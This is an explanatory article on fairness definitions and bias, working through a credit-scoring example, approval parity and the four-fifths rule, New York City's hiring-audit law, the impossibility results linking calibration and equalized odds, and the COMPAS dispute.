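# Fairness definitions and harmful bias in training data: from credit scoring to pretraining corpora

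## What a fairness audit compares, and what "bias" can mean

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions affect different groups of people, and of when the differences between groups are wrong. Most of the work concerns systems that predict something about a person and act on the prediction, such as whether a bank's loan applicant will repay or whether a defendant will come back to court for trial. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Machine learning researchers have since proposed many exact definitions of fairness, and a fairness audit checks a system against one or more of them.

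The same system often satisfies one definition of fairness and violates another. A failed audit also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the training data, the model, or the rule for acting on the model's predictions. Critics often describe the huge text collections used to train language models as biased, but most of the definitions are hard to apply there because researchers wrote them for decisions about applicants, and a text collection has no applicants.

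### The parts of a decision system

A lender's training data form a table with one row for each past applicant. Most columns hold features, the facts available when the person applied, such as income, debts and missed payments. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the person repaid. A learning algorithm uses these rows to build a model that turns a new applicant's features into a score, ideally the probability of repayment among people with the same features. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. According to the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, the rule with the lowest expected cost is generally also a threshold on a probability.

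The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a hypothetical bank earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, a loan earns 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. This bank should therefore refuse an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, even though the applicant would probably repay.

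Someone has to choose the label a model predicts, and the choice matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark in their *Introduction* that "creditworthiness" is a construct that arose from the business of lending, not something people have or lack like a physical trait. VantageScore 4.0, a common US credit score, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. They found that the most common source of such delinquencies among young adults was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills, with loans and credit cards accounting for far fewer. A model that predicts this label well can therefore be predicting something somewhat different from whether a person will repay a lender's loan.

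An auditor also needs a column for group. The law or an auditor forbids unjustified differences between protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait such as race or sex. In US lending, the list of traits comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation for the act, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. Checking one trait at a time may miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women. The women could not show sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination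 because Black men had not. Once the groups are fixed, the auditor can compute each group's base rate, which is the share of its members who have the outcome, such as repaying a loan.

Some unfairness doesn't appear in the audit's table. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the table includes only people who applied, so an audit will miss a lender that discouraged some people from applying. The usual fairness definitions also treat the decision as yes or no. A longer loan at a lower interest rate might have suited many of the people refused, but comparing approvals won't reveal that the lender never considered offering one.

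A pretraining corpus, the large text collection from which a language model first learns to predict words, lacks almost all of these parts. Its rows are documents, such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. The model's target is the next word or word fragment in the text, so the corpus has no recorded outcome comparable to repayment and no base rate in the lender's sense. It usually has no group column either, and it is unclear what one would contain, since a page's author, the people it describes and its readers may belong to different groups. The closest equivalent to approving a loan is keeping a document in the corpus, which developers do with a pretraining filter, a rule or classifier for selecting documents.

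### Two groups of loan applicants

In an invented example, a lender approved every applicant, so it knows who repaid. Groups A and B each had 1,000 applicants, and 800 people in A and 600 in B repaid, so the base rates of repayment are 80% and 60%. The lender then tests a new score on the same 2,000 people. The score rates 800 members of A and 400 members of B "high" and everyone else "low". In both groups, 90% of high-rated applicants and 40% of low-rated applicants repaid. Under the new rule, the lender would approve only high-rated applicants.

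| Group and rating | Repay | Default | Total | Share that repays | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 720 | 80 | 800 | 90% | approve |
| A, low | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% | refuse |
| A, all | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% | |
| B, high | 360 | 40 | 400 | 90% | approve |
| B, low | 240 | 360 | 600 | 40% | refuse |
| B, all | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% | |

The new rule is more profitable for the lender. At Google Research's prices, the early policy broke even, since 1,400 repaid loans earned $420,000 and 600 defaults cost the same amount. Approving only the high-rated applicants yields 1,080 repaid loans and 120 defaults, for a profit of $240,000. But the new rule also turns away 320 people who would have repaid, and 240 of them belong to B. Given the figures in this table, the rule is fair under some definitions of fairness and unfair under others.

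Hardly any real lender has such a table, because a lender ordinarily learns the outcome only for the people it approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites work in which tests on approved applicants alone misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms. A lender can avoid this problem by approving some people at random and accepting the extra defaults. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of this kind from a micro-lending business and names only three earlier papers with access to anything similar, all by Banasik and co-authors.

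Suppose the lender in the example had used the new rule from the beginning. Its records would cover 800 borrowers from A and 400 from B, with 90% of each group having repaid, so the data would not show the gap between the base rates. An auditor could still compare approval rates, which, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, requires no labels. But any comparison that involves repayment among all applicants would need some method for handling the missing outcomes. The same paper distinguishes cases in which a refused person's outcome exists but is hidden from cases in which no outcome exists. Loans look more like the latter, because someone who never received a loan could neither repay it nor default on it, and any claim that they "would have repaid" is hypothetical.

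### Three senses of "bias"

People who call a dataset biased may mean that it is inaccurate, that it accurately records something unjust, or that using it breaks the law. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mostly avoid using "bias" to describe socially objectionable disparities, because disciplines understand the word differently.

Statistical bias is systematic error, in which data or estimates from them differ in a consistent direction from the world as it is. The textbook gives the example of a shop whose delivery estimates are always a few hours too early. Mitchell and colleagues divide statistical bias in data into unrepresentative sampling and measurement error. Their example of measurement error comes from lending. Members of immigrant communities have historically often borrowed informally, so a record that counts only bank loans will understate how reliably they repay.

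Statistical bias can occur without any injustice between groups. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that if a lender tests its score only on borrowers it approved, it will overestimate how well the score works, because the riskiest applicants are missing from the test. This would happen even if all applicants belonged to one group.

Societal bias is the reverse case, in which the data accurately record an unjust world. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes it from statistical bias using the example of redlining, the discriminatory refusal of mortgages by neighbourhood. Redlining changed where people lived, so a dataset that lists their addresses correctly has societal bias but no statistical bias. If it gets some groups' addresses wrong, it has statistical bias as well. Collecting more data of the same kind, or recording it more carefully, would only describe the unjust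 situation more precisely. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects to definitions of bias as a departure from "truth", which leave out both the harm and the social conditions behind it.

The loan table has no statistical bias by construction, because it covers every applicant and contains no mistakes. Whether it has societal bias depends on why 60% of group B repaid compared with 80% of group A, which the table doesn't show. Using real US data, Bakker and colleagues report that 73% of Black Americans had a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report by age 30, compared with 36% of White Americans. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35% of such gaps. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that where people grew up accounts for at least 52% of the gaps between hometowns.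 Their evidence that childhood helps explain the gap between races is only suggestive. These findings don't settle what counts as unjust, but even a fully accurate record of late payments could reflect the effects of where borrowers grew up, which they didn't choose.

The two kinds of bias often occur together. Boston's Street Bump app used residents' smartphones to detect potholes, and the *Introduction* repeats Kate Crawford's observation that the app collected less data from poor districts and those with many elderly residents, where fewer people owned smartphones. Existing inequality therefore made the map of potholes inaccurate.

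Unlawful discrimination is conduct, so strictly speaking only a use of data can be discriminatory, not the data itself. US law distinguishes two forms. Disparate treatment means deciding based on a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

A lender can commit disparate treatment even when its data are accurate. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, part of the official commentary on the lending regulation, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but applicants aged 62 or over must receive at least as many points as the most favoured younger class. If a lender's accurate records showed that older applicants repay less often, a score that gave them fewer points for that reason would be statistically unbiased but would still break the rule.

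Conversely, societal bias need not make a decision unlawful. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, but it has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In its 2026 rule, the CFPB takes the position that the act does not authorize them. On that reading, a lender could approve 80% of A and 40% of B without violating the act, whatever the history behind B's lower repayment rate, as long as it did not intentionally design or apply its criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in court on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer was writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

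### Two kinds of harm

The senses of "bias" describe faults in data or in a decision, which are separate from the harms that result. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Representational harm is being demeaned, stereotyped or left out in how a system depicts people, and it can occur without anyone applying for something or being refused. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which takes the distinction from work by Barocas and others in 2017, gives search engines as an example. Researchers found that a search for "doctor" returned more images of men than of women, and that a search for "Black girls" led to pornographic sites when one for "white girls" did not.

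*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that representational harms often contribute to allocative ones, because people can later use a stereotype to justify denying others something, but that they are also damaging in their own right. The paper also notes that researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that result from a language model's text. It therefore adds a third category, capability fairness, which concerns whether a model performs equally well, or justifiably differently, across groups. Capability fairness is easier to test because it requires only a task and a way to mark the answers.

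Representational harm is much harder to define than a refused loan. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions often under-specify it. They borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something, such as insulting a person, and the effect this has on the world. They treat a language system's behaviour as the act and the harm as its effect. An auditor can count the model outputs that stereotype a group, but this is a count of acts, and the auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone how far they changed anyone's beliefs or standing. A pretraining corpus is even further removed from the harm, because a demeaning passage in it affects a model's users only through what the model learns from it.

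## Equal approval rates

Approval parity, also called demographic or statistical parity, requires a system to approve the same share of applicants from every group. In symbols, P(approve | A) = P(approve | B), where P(approve | A) is the probability that the lender approves a randomly chosen applicant from group A. The formula doesn't include repayment, so an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and the lender's decision.

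The lender's new rule approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so it violates approval parity. An auditor can report the gap as a difference, here 40 percentage points, or as an adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by a reference group's. With A as the reference group, B's ratio is 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5. When the lender approved everyone, the difference was 0 and the ratio was 1.

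The ratio and the difference can leave different impressions. Approval rates of 4% and 2% also give a ratio of 0.5, but they differ by only two percentage points. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.98, but the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's.

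Both figures also depend on the cutoff score, and a different cutoff could give different ones. In an example from CRA's *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a consultancy's guide to testing credit models, a cutoff of 600 approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, for a ratio of 0.6. Auditors therefore also compare the scores themselves, often with the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the lender's "high" rating is a score of 0.9 and its "low" rating is 0.4. The average is then 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, the standard deviation across all 2,000 applicants is about 0.245, and the standardized mean difference is about 0.82. According to CRA, some practitioners look more closely at anything above 0.3, though financial regulators have set no limit.

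Auditors also test whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. Suppose the lender had only five applicants from each group and approved four from A and two from B. The ratio would still be 0.5, but if six approvals fell at random among ten people, a gap at least this wide would appear about half the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 80% and 79% differ significantly, although the ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the gap serious.

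### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cutoff for the ratio is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule and adds that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

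Software developers have often treated the 80% cutoff as much more than that. Watkins and colleagues trace the confusion to a 2015 computer science paper that defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" whenever the ratio was 0.8 or lower. Several fairness toolkits adopted the cutoff. One of them, Aequitas, marked any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as a "pass" and applied the same range to other measures, such as false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no cutoff, so one data scientist borrowed 80% from another toolkit, Watkins and colleagues found.

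In court, they argue, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. A plaintiff must first choose the right population for comparison. If few of Brooklyn's firefighters are women, for instance, the plaintiff might compare the firefighters with the residents of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Judges then give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, which mainly helps regulators with limited resources screen cases.

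Proving a disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case. According to Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, the court next asks whether the practice has a substantial, legitimate justification, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer whose high school diploma requirement had a disparate impact must justify it by business necessity.

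Watkins and colleagues' objection is a good reason to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact" and to stop treating 0.8 as a pass mark. The ratio is still useful, because a lender with a ratio of 0.5 has a large gap in approval rates to explain.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bases its audits on this ratio. The law, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

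The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides each share by the highest one. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

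The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cutoff, because a group may do well around the middle of the range and badly near the top, where the employer is choosing. The calculation would fail with the lender's two-level score, because 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants have the high score, so that score is the median and nobody is above it.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that this law requires no specific action in response to an audit, however bad the result, though other discrimination laws still apply. Even a ratio of 0.33 wouldn't oblige an employer to act under this law. That is the ratio in one of the department's worked examples, where a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The department sets no standard for statistical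 significance. The required calculations omit age and disability, and they don't check whether the people selected could do the job. The law also doesn't cover software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply.

Pooling data from several employers and kinds of job can completely hide a disparity from auditors. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job. Across both jobs, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studies data from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, argues for testing each position separately.

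*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a real case of this kind. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the study reports ratios of 0.786 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for shortlisting to full-time jobs. It says a New York audit would miss these disparities. That is only partly fair, because the New York law covers shortlisting tools but does not require separate figures by salary or working hours.

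Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other cases, since an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

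The audits that employers publish may be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in that study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold unfavourable audits, because a low ratio on a public website could help someone sue them.

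Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, all they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this figure conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or in combination with sex.

Missing data make even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the department forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by assigning all the applicants of unknown group to one group, then calculating that group's rate if the tool had selected none or all of them. If the lender in the running example had 200 more applicants of unknown group, B's approval rate could range from 400/1,200 to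 600/1,200, and its ratio to A's 80% from 0.42 to 0.63. In the New York audits, the lower bound is below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. The assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the applicants of unknown group have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged official enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

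The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but did not commit to investigating all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits. More recently, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from another law firm, WilmerHale, told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement overall from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

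### The case for and against approval parity

The main practical advantage of approval parity is that it needs no trusted label. An auditor can therefore use it despite selective labels, or on a hiring tool that scores "culture fit", which may have no later outcome to check.

Comparing approval rates can also expose the effects of past exclusion. Suppose B's repayment rate is lower because banks refused its members ordinary loans for decades, leaving them with less wealth to fall back on. An accurate score would carry the effects of that history into new decisions, and a test of its accuracy wouldn't detect this. A comparison of approval rates would at least show the gap. Critics answer that a gap doesn't reveal its cause, and CRA notes that it may simply reflect differences in objective risk factors. This is true, so after finding a disparity, the legal inquiry goes on to consider justification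 and alternatives.

A more serious objection is that approval parity ignores ability to repay. To raise B's approval rate to 80%, the lender would have to approve 400 low-rated applicants, of whom 160 would repay and 240 would default. At the prices used earlier, this would cut its profit from $240,000 to $120,000. It could instead lower A's rate to 40% by refusing 400 high-rated applicants, which would leave a profit of $160,000. A lender that had to equalize the rates and cared only about profit would therefore lower A's rate, which would help nobody in B and turn away 360 people in A who would have repaid.

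Defenders can reply that the repayment label is open to dispute, since a credit score may be predicting unpaid phone bills. That objection applies to many real scores, but not to this example, where the label is correct by construction. They can also argue that lenders, rather than B, should bear the burden of past exclusion, but some of it would fall on the 240 new defaulters, through damaged credit records and debts they can't pay. Approval parity is easier to defend as a measurement than as a target. A ratio of 0.5 then gives the lender a reason to look for a model that is about as profitable but has a smaller gap. US lenders have run testing programmes for decades, but Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fair Lending Model* that lenders' methods for testing models and seeking alternatives vary widely.

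The other standard objection is that a lender can satisfy approval parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Suppose it approves A's 800 high-rated applicants and 800 randomly chosen applicants from B. The ratio of approval rates is exactly 1, but on average 320 of B's borrowers default, compared with 80 of A's. The lender also refuses about 80 high-rated applicants from B while approving about 480 low-rated ones. A lender that wanted to make B look like a bad risk could do this deliberately and later cite the defaults as evidence.

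In lending, an auditor can catch this by also comparing default rates. The lender's own records would show that 40% of B's borrowers defaulted compared with 10% of A's, and the auditor needs no information about refused applicants. But this check requires labels, which comparing approval rates does not, and it isn't possible where nobody records a meaningful outcome. Some of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined used randomly generated scores instead of real ones. Random scores tend to produce similar rates in every group, whatever the actual tool does to applicants.

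## Equal error rates, calibrated scores and why they conflict

Approval parity ignores whether people repay. Other definitions take repayment into account. An auditor can measure what share of the people who would repay were approved, or what share of the people approved went on to repay. The lender in the running example does badly on the first measure and well on the second.

### Four definitions that use repayment

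Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group, so P(approve | repays, A) = P(approve | repays, B). Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default, so P(approve | defaults, A) = P(approve | defaults, B). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly to fix a flaw in approval parity. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve the 80% of A and 60% of B who would repay, which violates approval parity even though the lender makes no mistakes. It satisfies equalized odds because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group.

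Predictive parity requires the same share of approved people to repay in every group, or P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B). Calibration compares the groups at each score, so among people with a score of 0.7, the same share must repay in A as in B. Many authors also require that share to equal the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most of A's approved applicants score 0.95 and most of B's score 0.75, those in A will repay more often, even though each score is accurate. This can't happen when there are only two scores and a cutoff between them, as in the running example.

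| Definition | What the auditor compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among repayers | 720/800 = 90% | 360/600 = 60% | violated |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus share approved among defaulters | 90%; 80/200 = 40% | 60%; 40/400 = 10% | violated |
| Predictive parity | Share that repays among the approved | 720/800 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% | satisfied |
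| Calibration | Share that repays at each rating | high 90%, low 40% | high 90%, low 40% | satisfied |

A rating therefore means the same thing to the lender in both groups, but applicants from B are less likely to get a loan than applicants from A, both among those who would repay and among those who would default. Because of selective labels, an ordinary lender can check predictive parity from its own records but can't directly check equal opportunity.

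### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova derived an identity that connects these quantities. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p would repay. The lender approves a share t of the repayers and a share f of the defaulters, so it approves Npt repayers and N(1 − p)f defaulters. Let v be the share of approved applicants who repay. Then (1 − v)/v is the number of approved defaulters for each approved repayer:

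(1 − v)/v = (1 − p)f / (pt)

Multiplying both sides by pt/(1 − p) gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

In group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and (1 − v)/v is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so f is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 and (1 − v)/v is again 1/9, so f is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1. Both results match the table.

Predictive parity makes v the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and so must the ratio of f to t. That ratio is 4/9 in A and 1/6 in B, so the lender can equalize t or f across the groups, but not both. If it approved 90% of B's repayers and 90% of B's approved borrowers repaid, as in A, it would satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity. But it would approve 15% of B's defaulters and 40% of A's, which violates equalized odds. When base rates differ, the only nontrivial way to satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds is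 v = 1, where the lender approves no defaulters.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores instead of decisions. The first of their three conditions is that the score must be calibrated in each group, so that the share of people who repay at each score equals that score. The other two are that the average score must be the same in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

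In the running example, where every score is either 0.9 or 0.4, repayers average 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Defaulters average 0.60 in A and 0.45 in B. The score is calibrated but fails the other two conditions, because both averages differ between the groups.

To prove the theorem, suppose repayers have the same average score x in groups A and B, and defaulters have the same average score y in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0 (unless everyone repays), and the score predicts perfectly.

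Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but don't guarantee it. If 70% of both groups repaid, a lender could satisfy every condition by giving everyone a score of 0.7, although the score would be useless for choosing among applicants. The theorem also covers human judgment, since the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others.

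Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, explains that unequal base rates also make approval parity conflict with equalized odds. If a share p of a group repays, and the lender approves a fraction t of repayers and f of defaulters, the group's approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f, which equals f + p(t − f). When t and f are the same in both groups but p is not, the approval rates can match only if t = f, which means the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

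### How far approximate fairness helps

No auditor expects exact equality, so the practical question is how close a system can come to satisfying all the definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score that nearly meets their three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions, but the version in their introduction doesn't quantify "close".

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on a weighted average of two gaps, which are the differences between the groups' average scores among repayers and among defaulters. A score's error for one person is its distance from the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0. If the score is calibrated, the weighted average must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by either group's average error. In the running example, the base rates differ by 0.2 and B's average error is 0.36, so at least one of the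 gaps must be 0.072 or more. Both are 0.15. The lender could perhaps halve them without improving its predictions, but it couldn't eliminate them.

With a base-rate gap of 0.02 and an average error of 0.2, the minimum would be only 0.004, which few auditors would care about. This helps explain the optimism of *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023). The paper showed that slightly relaxing the definitions makes a large set of models acceptable under criteria that seem incompatible, and concluded that fairness by several measures is much more achievable than researchers had believed. How much this helps a particular lender depends on its base rates and the accuracy of its predictions.

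A lender can also satisfy both calibration and equalized odds at a single cutoff, which neither impossibility result rules out. Suppose the lender uses a different score and approves 600 of A's 800 repayers and 50 of its 200 defaulters, and 450 of B's 600 repayers and 100 of its 400 defaulters. It then approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups. Approved applicants score 0.92 in A and 0.82 in B, and refused applicants score 0.57 and 0.33. Each score equals the share of those applicants who repay, so the score is calibrated. A cutoff of 0.7 produces these decisions, but predictive parity fails. Patty and Penn (2023) cite a 2021 result by Reich and Vijaykumar that good enough data allow this kind of reconciliation.

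In practice, calibration is also only approximate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to turn calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy both predictive parity and equal repayment rates among people refused. If the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the decisions violate each condition by at most six.

Weakening calibration doesn't remove the conflict. Some philosophers prefer base rate tracking, which requires only that the gap between two groups' average scores equal the gap between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this also conflicts with equalized odds. If x and y are the same in both groups, the average scores differ by the base-rate gap multiplied by x − y, so base rate tracking requires x − y = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

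Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that unequal errors can arise without differences in base rates, even from clean data, because a small group supplies too few examples to learn from. That is plausible, but the paper's formal bound is weaker than this claim. It shows that in the worst case, the expected ratio of the error in the rest of the population to the error in the group is at least 1/4. Equal errors can give a ratio of 1, so the bound doesn't rule them out.

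### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers derived these results during a public argument over COMPAS, software from the US company Northpointe that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing, and crime among friends and family, but not race. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the ratings mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

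In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) tested the software for the news organization ProPublica. They matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest doesn't prove a crime and many crimes lead to no arrest. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated those above 4 as "higher risk".

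| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk rating, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk rating, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk rating | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low-risk rating.

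Northpointe replied that the ratings were equally predictive for both races, a property called predictive parity. It said the unequal error rates came from applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions. It also said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", since an official who sees a rating doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend. In a separate rebuttal, Flores and colleagues found that the scores were calibrated by race.

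Chouldechova's identity supports part of the company's reply. For COMPAS, p is the share who reoffend, and p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders, the same share as of Black ones, and the share of flagged white defendants who reoffended had stayed at 59%, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32%, well below the 45% for Black defendants. A different cutoff would not have solved the problem either, because Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or above as high risk, the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white one rose to about three.

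ProPublica answered that the company was judging the software from the point of view of judges, not defendants. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, while 51% of all Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system could be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's.

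The same reply also confused the two kinds of error rate. It described 45% of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified, but the figure is the share of non-reoffending Black defendants who were rated higher-risk. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by this measure the software was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

ProPublica also found that, after controlling for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating. But it didn't control for much of what the questionnaire covers, including employment and housing, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the software treated otherwise identical people differently.

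*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its cutoff date incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the predictive values but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

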